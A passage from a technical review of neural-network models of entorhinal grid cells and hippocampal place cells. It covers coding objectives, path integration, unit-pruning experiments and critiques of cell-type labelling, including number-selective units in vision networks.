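| Change to training | Result |
|---|---|
| No capacity loss | One module |
| Smaller $\sigma_g$ | Place-like units |
| No conformal isometry loss | Several modules, with sheared lattices closer to squares |
| No separation loss, no path-invariance loss or no reordered paths | No clear spatial tuning |

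Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a module's joint activity formed a torus, as in the brain. They found this in a network trained without the capacity loss, because most of its units were in one module.

Schaeffer and colleagues write in their introduction that the grid cells emerge without hand-engineered inputs, internals or outputs. Nobody designed a target for individual units, but the losses depend on which pairs of moments have positions within 5 cm of each other, and the training program calculates this by adding up the true velocities. The network therefore learns path integration from a perfect path integrator, as supervised networks do, although it receives only relative positions. The recurrent weights also depend only on velocity, so the same movement uses the same weights everywhere, which makes a repeating code easier to learn. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open what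 determines the number of modules, their spacings and the shape of their lattices.

### Why some objectives give one module and others several

Dorrell and Whittington explain why several modules appear by a difference between linear and nonlinear objectives. A group of $N$ neurons that are each either on or off can distinguish $N$ positions if each neuron is on at only one position, but up to $2^N$ if each position has its own combination of active neurons. For ten neurons, that is 10 positions compared with 1,024.

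Grid modules encode position through a restricted kind of combination. Suppose that, along a line of evenly spaced positions, three neurons take turns firing in a pattern that repeats every three steps, and four others do so in a pattern that repeats every four. Together the seven neurons distinguish 12 positions, because the combined pattern repeats only after 12 steps. A single module of seven neurons would distinguish seven.

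A linear decoder has trouble reading out positions that are encoded by combinations of active neurons. Suppose two neurons represent four positions as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the decoder should output 1 at the last position and 0 at the others. The best weighted sum, including a constant term, gives −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Applying a threshold at 0.5 would make the output exact, but a threshold is nonlinear. If each position had its own neuron, a weighted sum would be exact without a threshold.

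The same problem arises when the objective compares codes directly. Suppose one network gives identical codes to one pair of locations (similarity 1) and completely different codes to another pair (similarity 0), while a second network has a similarity of 0.5 for both pairs. Summing the similarities gives 1 for both networks, even though the first cannot distinguish the two locations in one pair. With $\sigma_g = 0.4$, the separation loss is about 1.00 for the first network and 0.09 for the second. Moving well-separated codes further apart barely reduces the separation loss, so training concentrates on the locations that the network still confuses.

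Dorrell and Whittington optimised non-negative codes of fixed length under both kinds of objective. When neurons were scarce, they found:

| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

When there were more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells were best in all four cases. Whether neurons are scarce in a real animal depends on how much space it has to represent and at what resolution. If each of 10,000 place cells represented a square 5 cm across, they would cover 25 m², far more than a laboratory box. The argument for grid cells therefore depends on wild animals moving through larger areas, or on the brain needing finer resolution.

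This account fits the models built so far. Networks trained to predict place cells through a linear readout, or to preserve distances, have produced a single module unless their designers built in more. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules are the best solution: the self-supervised network and their own earlier model in *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022). Both use the nonlinear objective that they and their co-authors proposed, so the two results are not fully independent.

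### Aligned lattices as evidence for path integration

The best modelling evidence that path integration matters is the orientation of the lattices. Models trained only to encode position can produce hexagonal maps, but their lattices fall into two groups rotated about 30 degrees from each other. Dorrell and Whittington report this pattern for centre-surround place cells and for the distance-preserving loss. When the same kinds of loss are part of a path-integration task, the lattices share the same orientation.

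The two requirements favour opposite arrangements. If all the cells in a module have the same lattice, they all confuse the same sets of locations, so rotating some of the lattices would improve the encoding. For path integration, however, the network has to turn the code for any location into the code for a location one step away. In its simplest form this requires

$$g(x+\Delta x) = W(\Delta x)\,g(x) \quad\text{for every } x,$$

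so the same matrix $W(\Delta x)$ has to work everywhere. A code satisfies this if it consists of a limited number of waves, because a step changes only the phase of each wave. A basic hexagonal map is a constant plus three waves. All the shifted copies of that map use the same seven components, which are the constant and a sine and a cosine for each wave. A lattice at another angle needs six more components. Shifted lattices are therefore cheap for a path integrator, and rotated ones are expensive.

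This is stronger evidence than finding hexagons in a path-integrating network, because the researchers can compare similar objectives with and without path integration. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of path integration, because Pettersen and others used a feedforward network for pure encoding and a recurrent one for path integration. The comparison also shows only what path integration adds to a code that other parts of the objective have already made hexagonal.

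An eLife reviewer questioned whether real modules are as uniform as this argument requires. In experiments, a grid cell's firing spots differ systematically in peak rate, and cells in the same module differ slightly but consistently in orientation and spacing. Dorrell and Whittington agreed that their review should discuss these differences. They replied that nobody has measured the 30-degree offsets in animals, and that the path-integrating networks of Sorscher and colleagues also have a spread of orientations. Small variations therefore don't undermine the comparison, but they do count against a theory that requires exact copies.

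All three reviewers also thought the review had overstated the experimental evidence for path integration. One noted that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents and that the receptor-deletion study has other possible interpretations. Dorrell and Whittington agreed and promised to moderate their wording. They still think the experiments, the circuit models and the trained networks together point to path integration.

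### A path integrator with place-like units and no grid cells

Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, trained a network that path integrates without grid cells. Its 500 recurrent units feed 100 output units, and all activity is non-negative. The network receives velocity and a signal identifying which of six rooms it is in, but not its starting position. The training target is its x and y coordinates, with a penalty on recurrent activity.

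The coordinates come from a fixed formula applied to the output units. The formula first gives each output unit $i$ a centre, which is the average location of the animal weighted by the unit's activity $p_i$. The position estimate is then the average of these centres, weighted by the units' current activity:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_t[p_i(t)\,x_t]}{\mathbb{E}_t[p_i(t)]}, \qquad \hat x_t = \frac{\sum_i p_i(t)\,\mu_i}{\sum_i p_i(t)}.$$

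The formula has no trainable weights, but position errors pass back through it and change the network, so it is not a probe. After training, about half the output units were silent in the square room. The active ones mostly had single, round firing fields like those of place cells, and the most active recurrent units fired along walls. Neither layer had grid-like units.

The output layer has no grid cells, which follows almost directly from the formula. A unit that fires equally at 20 cm and 80 cm along a track has its centre at 50 cm, where it may not fire at all. Grid cells in a module have firing spots all over the floor, so their centres are all near the middle of the room. An output layer made of grid cells would therefore always give a position near the middle. Pettersen and colleagues acknowledge that using a single centre for each unit may limit what the network can learn.

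Their result for the recurrent layer is more informative, because the formula does not apply to it directly. But the network starts without knowing where it is and has to work out its position from encounters with the walls, which may favour wall-related units. The rooms are also enclosed, so the network never has to track a long journey through open space, where a repeating code should be most useful. Like many networks in the sweep, this one path integrated without hexagonal units. It also developed place-like units without grid cells or place-cell targets. Pettersen and colleagues say that their result does not rule out a role for grid cells in path integration.

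In the model, hexagonal order appeared in the arrangement of the place-field centres. In the more open rooms, the centres clustered near the points of a roughly hexagonal lattice when the researchers combined 100 long walks, but the pattern was less pronounced in a single walk. The researchers looked for the same arrangement in recordings from mice and found some clustering, but most animals had no obvious lattice.

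### Grid-like and place-like units in one network

Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network without giving it position information in any form. The network received 1,024 noisy, partly masked sensory signals, along with movement speed and the size of the latest turn, and learned to predict the next set of signals. Each signal varied smoothly and randomly across the floor. Half of the 2,048 recurrent units received this input directly. Each unit could only excite or only inhibit the others, as most neurons do (Dale's law).

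In the main network, 58 units had grid scores above 0.3 and met the other criteria for grid cells, and 307 counted as place-like. When Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1, the number of grid-like units rose from 58 to 542, or from about 3% of the network to 26%. They explain that the extra units include some with triangular patterns distorted near the walls. The main network also had more grid-like units than usual. Across ten random seeds, networks averaged 30.0 grid-like units at the stricter threshold (standard deviation 19.2) and 299.4 place-like units (standard deviation 4.9).

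The paper's evidence for place-like units is much firmer than its evidence for grid cells. Its main claim, that the two kinds of unit coexist across 1,000 training configurations, depends on the threshold for counting units as grid-like, which is 0.1 in that sweep. Even 0.3 is lenient by the standards of the earlier dispute, in which smoothed noise often scored above 0.37. The classification rule uses fixed cutoffs and does not compare the units with noise maps. Such a comparison would be especially useful here because the sensory signals are smoothed noise, and units that combine them could have evenly spaced bumps without having a lattice.

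The ablations still suggest that the circuit matters. When Wang and colleagues removed Dale's law, the number of grid-like units at the stricter threshold fell from 58 to 3. When they let each unit learn a constant offset, which can replace inhibition from other units, the number fell to zero. Removing the motion input eliminated neither kind of unit, probably because the network could infer movement from the changing sensory signals. The network produced only one module.

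The sensory signals are smoothed noise, which has its greatest power at zero frequency, so they do not favour a band of frequencies as the centre-surround target does. If the grid-like units are genuine, something else must produce their spacing, perhaps inhibition and noise within the network. Wang and colleagues chose smoothing widths from 6 to 12 cm, which set how quickly the signals vary across the floor, but they do not report how the spacing of about 26 cm depends on this choice.

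### Choices that remain

These models mostly replace one set of design choices with another. Instead of choosing the width of a simulated place cell, the designer chooses the range over which distances must match, or how far apart two locations and two codes must be to count as different. Xu and colleagues choose the groups that become modules, and Wang and colleagues choose the sensory signals and the rules for connections. Requiring equal distances in all directions nearly specifies a hexagonal lattice, because it penalises the directional differences that a square lattice produces.

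Some of the new choices are still easier to defend. An animal plausibly benefits from telling locations apart, reaching the same code by different routes and judging short distances accurately. Researchers can justify these requirements without knowing what a grid cell looks like. It is much harder to justify a place cell with an inhibitory surround of exactly the right strength that way. Dorrell and Whittington would also keep a model that needs specific parameter values, as long as it makes useful predictions.

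One eLife reviewer questioned the search for extra requirements. If path integration and efficient coding produce only one module, the reviewer argued, researchers can add a nonlinear objective to get several, but they could equally conclude that the brain has several modules for a different reason, which needs a different theory. Dorrell and Whittington replied that they could be wrong, but that no alternative explanation currently exists. Their coding argument has some support beyond the feature it was built to explain, because they also used it to predict that successive modules should be rotated by small angles relative to one another, which matches recordings.

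## Removing the grid-like units to see whether the network needs them

Researchers have judged all of these models mainly by their rate maps, which show where a unit is active but not whether the network uses that unit to track position. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*, tested this by removing units from a trained path integrator. Removing the units with the highest grid scores did about as much harm as removing random units. The network relied much more on a group of units with striped maps.

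### Striped units in a network trained in three environments

Schøyen and colleagues used the simple recurrent network of Sorscher and colleagues, with 4,096 ReLU units and the DoS target that had already produced hexagons. They trained it in three square environments, 2.2 m on a side, each with a new random arrangement of simulated place cells. Real place cells reshuffle in a similar way, called global remapping, when an animal moves between enclosures. The network received the place-cell activity for its starting point and then 20 velocity inputs. It learned to track position in all three environments, and some of its units had hexagonal maps.

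Schøyen and colleagues sorted the units by rotating each rate map through a full circle and recording how well it matched the original at every angle. They left out 954 units that were silent everywhere and 11 that were unusually active, and an algorithm grouped the other 3,131 into 18 clusters. Three clusters contained band-like units, which fire in parallel stripes across the floor, and the stripes of each cluster ran at about 60 degrees to those of the other two. The researchers combined these three clusters by hand into a group of 604 "toroidal cells", because their joint activity formed a torus.

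It may seem odd that stripes can form the same shape as a module of grid cells. Consider a set of units whose stripes all run in the same direction and repeat every 80 cm, but are shifted relative to one another. Together they indicate how far the animal is through the current 80 cm cycle. This is an angle, $\theta_1$, so the set's possible states form a ring. A second set, with stripes at 60 degrees to the first, gives another angle, $\theta_2$, and two independent angles specify a point on a torus. The third set adds nothing new, because its wavevector is the difference between the other two:

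$$k_3 = k_2 - k_1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_3 = \theta_2 - \theta_1 .$$

A torus in a network's activity is therefore not evidence that the network has hexagonal units.

Only 56 of the toroidal units were among the 604 units with the highest grid scores. Two random groups of 604 from a network of 4,096 would share about 89 units, and Schøyen and colleagues put the probability of an overlap this small at around one in 10,000. Excluding silent units, which cannot belong to the toroidal group and have no meaningful grid score, leaves 3,142 active units and raises the expected overlap to about 116. However, the way the score is defined partly explains the small overlap, because a striped map matches itself only after a half-turn and so should score poorly for sixfold symmetry.

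In some respects the toroidal units were more like real grid cells than the high scorers were. Their population activity formed a torus in all three environments, and their patterns mostly shifted together between environments, rotating by less than 2 degrees on average. The high scorers' population activity formed no simple shape, although their patterns also shifted together to some extent. A researcher looking for the network's grid cells would therefore choose the high scorers based on rate maps but the toroidal units based on population activity.

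### The pruning experiment

To prune a unit, Schøyen and colleagues set all its recurrent and velocity input weights to zero, which silences a ReLU unit. They then measured the position error at the end of a 20-step walk. Their methods describe no retraining of the readout or any other remaining weights. A fixed rule converted place-cell output to position by averaging the preferred locations of the three most active outputs. This was therefore a fixed-readout ablation that removed units from both the recurrent loop and the readout's input.

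The researchers removed units ten at a time, in random order within each group. The error rose at a similar rate for high-scoring and randomly chosen units, and faster for toroidal units. Removing 50 toroidal units left the torus in place but made one of its holes less distinct. After 200 were removed, which is a third of the group and 5% of the network, the torus had broken down and the network could barely path integrate. Removing 200 randomly chosen units left the torus intact.

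Pruning units in the recurrent loop can increase the error in two ways. It can corrupt the network's running estimate of position, or it can leave the estimate intact but deprive the readout of some of its usual input. In the first case, the error should accumulate. If the network misjudges each step by 1 mm in the same direction, it will be off by 2 cm after 20 steps. In the second case, the added error should be roughly the same throughout the walk. Schøyen and colleagues removed 100 units and tracked the error over time. When the units were grid-like, the error stayed almost constant, which they take as a sign that these units do more to produce the place-cell output than to update the position.

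This is suggestive evidence, but the walks were very short. The simulated animal moved at about 1 m/s on average and each step lasted 0.02 seconds, so a walk covered only about 40 cm, while the patterns of the high-scoring units repeated about every 84 cm. If the grid-like units prevent a slow drift on longer journeys, these walks could easily have been too short to show it.

Fitting a new readout after removing the units, as others have done with vision networks, would more cleanly separate damage to the network's ability to track position from damage to the original readout. If the new readout recovered the position, the network would not have needed the removed units to track it.

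Schøyen and colleagues pruned each of the 18 clusters and found that two clusters besides the toroidal units also had a large effect on the error. Both were small and contained units that fired along the walls. These units may correct the position estimate at boundaries or keep the network's activity stable, but the researchers did not investigate this.

### Integrating one direction at a time

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, looked for the mechanism by cutting connections between groups of units in a trained network. They found that velocity information went first to the band-like units. As Dorrell and Whittington explain the result, the network splits a two-dimensional problem into one-dimensional ones. Each set of band-like units behaves as a ring attractor, a circuit that holds a single bump of activity at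 some point on a ring until an input pushes it round. The bump's position is the angle $\theta_i$, and movement changes it according to

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = k_i \cdot v ,$$

where $v$ is the velocity and $k_i$ is the wavevector of the stripes. Only movement across the stripes counts. With stripes 80 cm apart, a 20 cm step straight across them moves the bump a quarter of the way round the ring. The same step at 60 degrees to that direction moves it an eighth of the way. Two rings with stripes in different directions are enough to track any movement on the floor.

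The network can then assemble a grid unit by adding the three sets of stripes and cutting off negative values:

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\theta_1-a_1)+\cos(\theta_2-a_2)+\cos(\theta_3-a_3)\big],$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ set the position of the lattice and $a_3 = a_2 - a_1$. This step needs no memory, since the current angles determine the grid unit's current activity. If all the grid units worked this way and sent nothing back to the rings, removing them would leave the angles untouched.

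Dorrell and Whittington attribute the hexagonal patterns to the readout target and the band of spatial frequencies it favours. On this account, the units that look most like neurons in the brain help produce an output that the researchers chose, while the less familiar striped units carry out the navigation.

Chu and colleagues themselves give the grid units a larger role. They describe band and grid units as coordinating to carry out path integration, after which the grid units output the location. The pruning results are compatible with either account. Dorrell and Whittington write that the network can path integrate without the grid cells, but the experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. Removing high-scoring units did raise the error, though no faster than removing random ones.

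Other networks also suggest that stripes form more readily than hexagons. Dorrell and Whittington report that Pettersen and others trained a network with the distance-preserving loss and found that band-like units did the integrating. Without the distance rule, the networks of Xu and colleagues had striped or other non-hexagonal maps. When Wang and colleagues simply joined an earlier place-cell model to a part with velocity input, that part developed irregular stripes or several peaks, but no hexagonal lattices. The last two sets of maps do not show which units kept track of position, but they fit the idea that hexagons need some further pressure.

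### Knockouts by cell type

Two years before the pruning study, Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, also found that grid-like units were no more important than others. They studied the many entorhinal neurons that fit no standard type, which they call heterogeneous cells. They used two gated networks with place-cell targets, an LSTM and a simpler design called a UGRNN, which had predicted recordings from mice especially well.

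The researchers silenced every unit whose grid score exceeded a threshold, then silenced the same number of heterogeneous units instead, using 100 random samples. They did the same for border-like units.

| Units silenced at the lowest threshold | Share of the layer |
|---|---|
| Grid score above 0.3 | 21–24% |
| Border score above 0.5 | 16–20% |

Performance fell by at most 1–4%, even with these large groups removed. When Nayebi and colleagues raised the thresholds, to as much as 1.2 for the grid score, removing the units that still counted as grid-like or border-like reduced performance about as much as removing heterogeneous ones. At the lowest grid threshold, silencing grid-like units hurt performance slightly more than silencing heterogeneous units in the UGRNN, and slightly less in the LSTM.

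Unlike the pruning study, these knockouts could not disturb the running estimate of position, because the silenced units were in a layer outside the recurrent loop, as in the network of Banino and colleagues. The experiment therefore shows that the readout did not depend especially on grid-like units, but it does not show which units did the integrating.

The rule for converting output to position probably also hid some of the damage. Nayebi and colleagues, like Schøyen and colleagues, estimated position by averaging the preferred locations of the three most active outputs. Suppose the inputs to the four most active outputs are 3, 2.5, 2 and 1, and a knockout weakens them all by a quarter, to 2.25, 1.88, 1.5 and 0.75. The place-cell predictions get worse, but the same three outputs are still the most active, so the estimated position does not change. A small loss of position accuracy in centimetres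 may therefore accompany a larger loss in predicting place-cell activity, which is the task the network was trained to do.

### Redundancy, scores and activity levels

The network could depend on its grid-like units and still perform well after losing some of them, if it has many. Schøyen and colleagues removed at most 360 units in their cluster experiments, and their group of 604 highest scorers was sized to match the number of toroidal units, so other units with nearly the same scores may have remained. Removing 200 toroidal units took out a third of that group, while removing 200 high scorers may have taken out a smaller share of the network's grid-like units. Nayebi and colleagues avoided this problem by removing every unit above the threshold, but they did so outside the loop.

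The ranking is also doubtful because smoothed noise can have a high grid score. Schøyen and colleagues ranked units by total score across three environments, so a unit could qualify without being hexagonal in all of them. They pruned the 604 in random order, mixing the best lattices with the worst. The high scorers did not form a torus, which is a warning sign because a real module of shifted lattices should form one. The pruning may have compared a coordinated group of striped units with a loose collection of units that happened to score well.

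The cluster experiments address part of this objection. The algorithm grouped units by their whole curve of rotational matches instead of a single score, and some of the 18 clusters contained only grid-like units. Schøyen and colleagues singled out the toroidal group and the two border-like clusters as strongly affecting the error, so the grid-like clusters evidently mattered less.

A third difficulty is that the groups may have differed in average activity. Silencing a unit removes its input to other units, and the amount removed is proportional to its activity. If two units have equal outgoing weights, silencing one with an average activity of 2 removes four times as much input as silencing one with an average of 0.5. The recurrent units in this network have no bias term and depend on one another's activity to stay active. Removing a strongly active group could therefore disrupt the whole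 network, even if the group carried no special information about position. Schøyen and colleagues do not describe matching the groups for activity. One check would be to hold each pruned unit at its average activity instead of zero, which would remove its information about position but keep its average contribution.

The random baseline was certainly too weak. The random selections came from all 4,096 units, including 954 silent ones whose removal has no effect on the network. Of every 200 units removed at random, about 47 would have been silent and 29 toroidal. Removing 200 active units would have required pruning about 260 at random. Correcting for this would narrow the gap between toroidal and random units. It would also make the high scorers look less important, because removing them did only as much harm as removing random groups that were nearly a quarter silent.

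Of these objections, unequal activity is the most serious for the claim that the toroidal units integrate movement. The torus and the network's accuracy broke down together, which would happen if the torus held the position estimate, but could also happen if the network lost too much of its overall activity. Chu and colleagues' connection-cutting experiments make the first explanation more likely because they trace velocity information to the band-like units by a different method.

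### Disrupting grid cells in animals

Dorrell and Whittington review several kinds of evidence that animals need grid cells for path integration. Rats with damage to the medial entorhinal cortex path integrate poorly. Mice with mutations that cause Alzheimer's-like disease have disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration. People at genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease show weaker signs of grid coding long before they have other symptoms. The most specific evidence is still the study in which Gil and colleagues removed NMDA receptors from regions behind the hippocampus in mice. The deletion disrupted grid cells and path integration but not other spatial cells.

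The lesions and diseases affect much more than grid cells. The medial entorhinal cortex also contains border cells and head-direction cells, and *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) points out that it has neurons whose activity ramps up or down with position. *Impaired path integration is associated with early tau pathology* (2026), a University of Cambridge conference poster, reports that mice with an early build-up of tau, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, were impaired at path integration but could still navigate by visible cues. Their place cells were also disrupted, which shows how hard it is to isolate one cell type with a disease model.

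The receptor experiment is more specific, but unlike pruning, it left in place the neurons that would have been grid cells, though they had lost their regular firing pattern. If the brain worked like the network that Chu and colleagues describe, damage to an integrator upstream would disrupt both the grid pattern and the animal's sense of position. The disrupted grid cells would then be a symptom of that damage, although the survival of other spatial cells in these mice makes a widespread upstream fault less likely.

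The animal and network experiments also use different baselines. Removing high-scoring units impaired the network, but removing random units impaired it as much. The corresponding animal experiment would disrupt an equal number of other entorhinal neurons and compare the two impairments. Without that comparison, the behavioural results do not contradict the pruning results as directly as they seem to.

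The clearer mismatch is in the mechanism. In the hand-built model in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009), the grid cells integrate velocity and heading, so removing them would remove the integrator. The estimated connections in the entorhinal cortex fit this kind of circuit, in which direction-sensitive grid cells update the position. Dorrell and Whittington know of no trained network that path integrates with such cells. They conclude that the brain and the standard trained networks seem to work in fundamentally different ways, even though both contain hexagonal maps.

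Chu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion and propose that the brain may also have band cells upstream of its grid cells. Krupic, Burgess and O'Keefe reported neurons with band-like periodic firing in the rat entorhinal cortex in 2012, which gives the idea some support, but a trained network with an artificial readout target is weak evidence for it. Schøyen and colleagues suggest silencing specific cell types in animals while they navigate a virtual maze or a water maze. They would track performance over time because other neurons might take over from the silenced ones. The error would then jump and later decline, and an experimenter who tested the animals only after recovery might wrongly conclude that the silenced cells had never mattered.

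## Place, number and face units in networks not trained for them

The networks in the pruning and knockout experiments had all learned to track position, so their units could be expected to carry spatial information. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (Luo, Mok and Love, 2024) reports units resembling place, head-direction and border cells both in networks trained only to name objects in photographs and in untrained networks with random weights. Other groups have reported units selective for numbers and faces in similar networks. These results give researchers a null baseline for claims about brain-like units, but some of the conclusions drawn from them need more evidence than a baseline provides.

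### Spatial units in object-recognition networks

Luo and colleagues built a virtual laboratory containing a square area in which a simulated animal could move. At each of 289 locations on a 17-by-17 grid, they took 24 pictures, 15 degrees apart. They passed the 6,936 pictures one at a time through trained and untrained versions of two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and of a vision transformer.

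Luo and colleagues then froze the networks and fitted linear decoders to the units' activity. The decoders used the activity from a single picture to predict the animal's coordinates, its heading and its distance to the nearest wall. They tested the decoders on locations left out of the fitting and measured location error as a fraction of the area's width.

They plotted the errors but did not tabulate them. When they fitted the decoders on 30% of the locations, every network, trained or untrained, did better than random guessing or always guessing the centre. Trained VGG-16 had lower errors than untrained VGG-16, and its middle and late layers generally did better than its early ones, except for the second-to-last layer.

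These baselines are easy to beat. Always guessing the centre gives an average error of about 0.41, if error is measured as straight-line distance. Neighbouring grid points are only 0.0625 apart, and for a left-out location away from the edges, there is a 94% chance that at least one of its eight neighbours is in the training set. A program that used no network and returned the location of the most similar training picture might often be wrong by only 6 to 9% of the width. Comparing the networks with such a program would show how much they add to the location information already in the pictures.

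To label units, Luo and colleagues adapted criteria from neuroscience and from Banino and colleagues:

| Label | What the rule measures |
|---|---|
| Place | whether the unit has a firing field covering between 10 grid squares and half the area |
| Head-direction | how strongly the unit's average activity over 24 directions favours one side of the circle |
| Border | how much more active the unit is along one wall than in the centre |

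The border score for a unit is

$$\max_i \frac{b_i - c}{b_i + c},$$

where $b_i$ is its mean activity near wall $i$ and $c$ its mean activity in the centre. The cutoff is 0.5, which a unit exceeds if it is more than three times as active near one wall as in the centre. Luo and colleagues give no corresponding cutoff for head-direction units.

Many units in VGG-16 met these criteria, and most of those met more than one. The criteria make some overlap likely. For example, a unit that fires evenly in the three rows of squares along one wall, and nowhere else, has the highest possible border score, and it also counts as a place unit because its field covers 51 squares.

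Ordinary visual responses can also produce all of these labels. Suppose a poster half a unit wide hangs on the front wall of the room, 2.8 units from the centre of the area, which is 2 units wide. The poster spans about 16 degrees of the view from the near edge of the area and about 8 degrees from the far edge. A unit that detects only the poster will be active only when the animal faces that wall, and more active when the animal is close to it, so it could count as a head-direction unit, a place unit or both.

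### Excluding units and refitting the decoder

Luo and colleagues next excluded growing numbers of units and fitted a new decoder to the rest each time.

| Units excluded | Effect on decoding |
|---|---|
| Highest scores for place, direction or border tuning | minimal, even when a large share was excluded |
| The same number chosen at random | similar to excluding the highest scorers |
| Largest weights in the original decoder | errors rose as more were excluded, but decoding remained possible |

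Luo and colleagues conclude that spatial cell types are unnecessary for spatial cognition. In a short conference version, they call the exclusions "lesions", which suggests damage to a working system. But they retrained the decoder after each exclusion, so the experiment was an ablation with a refitted readout.

A refitted decoder can lose most of its inputs and still work well. Suppose each of 4,000 units indicates an animal's position along a track, with an independent error of 1 m. Averaging them all reduces the error to $1/\sqrt{4000}$ m, or 1.6 cm. Removing any half of the units raises the error to 2.2 cm, and removing any 90% raises it to 5 cm.

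The small effect of the exclusions is therefore good evidence that information about position is spread over many units. It cannot show that no mechanism uses the excluded units, because only the decoder used position in the experiment, and Luo and colleagues replaced it after every exclusion. A brain region that receives input mainly from place cells cannot be replaced this way, so it might fail if those cells stopped firing, even though a researcher could still decode the animal's position from other neurons.

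Most units met more than one criterion, so removing the highest-scoring place units still left the decoder with many other spatial units, except perhaps at the highest exclusion rates. Ranking units by decoder weight is also imperfect, because a weight depends on the scale of the unit's activity. A unit whose activity ranges from 0 to 10 needs only a tenth of the weight of one that ranges from 0 to 1 to make the same contribution. Luo and colleagues do not describe putting the units on a common scale, so they may have missed some of the most useful units.

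A network that uses position provides a more direct test, as in the pruning experiments on path integrators. *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016), Kanitscheider and Fiete's study of networks trained to localise themselves, reports that hidden units with stronger connections to the classification outputs tended to be less spatially selective. This hints that the most map-like units need not be the most important. However, the paper identifies some of the less selective units with context cells, so they may have helped to distinguish environments instead of locations.

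### The reviews and the null-hypothesis reply

eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* with an editorial assessment that described the findings as important but the direct evidence for the conclusion as incomplete. The three accompanying reviews raise several objections.

The most serious objection is that the units may be responding to the scenery. One reviewer noticed that the walls of the virtual room had strong, distinctive features, and pointed out that several types of spatial cell in rodents keep their tuning in the dark. In a dark virtual room, all 6,936 pictures would be identical, so every unit would have a flat map and no decoder could do better than a constant guess. Another reviewer noted that when experimenters move a landmark around a real animal, the preferred directions of its head-direction cells rotate together, including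 those of cells tuned to directions facing away from the landmark. The preferred directions of independent visual detectors would not rotate together in this way.

The same reviewer thought the tuning was weaker than in the brain. Place units without directional tuning were a small minority in the networks, whereas many hippocampal cells are not strongly directional. The criterion for place units also left out the standard measure of how much a cell's firing reveals about location.

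Another reviewer pointed out that the study leaves out grid cells. Luo and colleagues took their head-direction and border criteria from Banino and colleagues but did not report grid scores. A grid cell's hexagonal lattice would be much harder to explain as a response to posters and walls, so the study has little bearing on whether grid cells arise without spatial training.

Two reviewers objected to the decoding. One wrote that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising and does not measure spatial cognition. A stronger experiment would remove the tuned units from a network that navigates. The other argued that training a decoder on positions had in effect turned an object-recognition network into a navigation network. This is wrong about the network's units, which did not change when the decoder was trained, but the decoder was taught the positions. Luo and colleagues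 replied that linear decoding is standard practice and that decoding also worked in untrained networks. The result from untrained networks shows that object training was unnecessary, but not what the decoder contributed, because Luo and colleagues fitted decoders to those networks too.

Luo and colleagues replied mainly that they had offered the networks as null models, not as a model of the brain. They argued that before researchers claim a special role for a new cell type, they should check whether the same criteria would find it in a system with no spatial purpose. The study makes a good case for this check. One reviewer accepted the null hypothesis but wanted a quantitative comparison with recordings, which the study did not make. If a rule labelled 30% of units as place cells in both a random network and a hippocampus, the count would not distinguish the hippocampus, but if it labelled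 only 3% in the network, the difference would need an explanation.

Luo and colleagues also go further in the paper than in the reply, writing that the search for cell types should be "relegated to history". A null model for labelling rules cannot support that conclusion. As the reviewer noted, the case for place cells also rests on experiments that manipulate them in animals. Luo and colleagues planned to blur the pictures to match rodent vision, try other environments and test for remapping. In December 2025, eLife still listed the paper as not revised.

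### Number-selective units and the significance test

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) made a similar argument about the number sense, the ability of people and animals to judge roughly how many things they see. They trained a convolutional network on about 1.2 million photographs to choose among 1,000 labels, and it labelled 49.9% of new pictures correctly. They then showed it pictures of 1 to 30 dots and recorded the responses of the 37,632 units in the last layer before the classifier.

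The 336 pictures were divided into three stimulus sets, each with seven pictures for each of 16 numbers. In the standard set, all the dots were about the same size. The second set kept the total area of the dots and their average distance apart constant. The third used varied shapes and, for numbers above four, kept the outline around the whole group constant. A unit counted as number-selective if an analysis of variance found an effect of number at P < 0.01 and no significant effect of stimulus set or of the interaction between the two. Of all the units tested, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion.

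In a layer of 40,000 units with no preference for any number, the expected number of false positives is

$$40{,}000 \times 0.01 = 400.$$

In the layer that Nasr and colleagues tested, about 376 units would be expected to pass by chance. The count in any one network could differ from this, especially because units in a convolutional layer share weights. The standard deviation would be about 20 if all the units were independent, and about 140 if they passed or failed in groups of 49, one for each position at which the network applies the same filter. Even the larger figure is far too small for chance to explain the 3,601 units that passed.

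Testing the selected units on new pictures removes most of the false positives. Of the 400 units that passed by chance, only about 4 would pass again at the same threshold. New pictures also prevent a misleading tuning curve. Even a unit with random responses will respond most, on average, to one of the 16 numbers. If a researcher groups units by that number and plots the same data, the curve has a peak even though none of the units is tuned. With new pictures, a random unit would prefer the same number only one time in 16. This artefact cannot fully explain the published curves, however, because they decline gradually on either side of the peak, whereas noise alone would give an isolated spike.

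In all of these pictures, the total length of the outlines increases with the number of dots, and testing on new pictures cannot remove this confound. For $n$ round dots with a fixed total area $A$, the total length is $2\sqrt{\pi A n}$, so it grows by a factor of about 5.5 from 1 dot to 30. In the standard set, it grows by a factor of 30. A unit that responds to total edge length would therefore vary with number in both sets, and in any new pictures from the same program.

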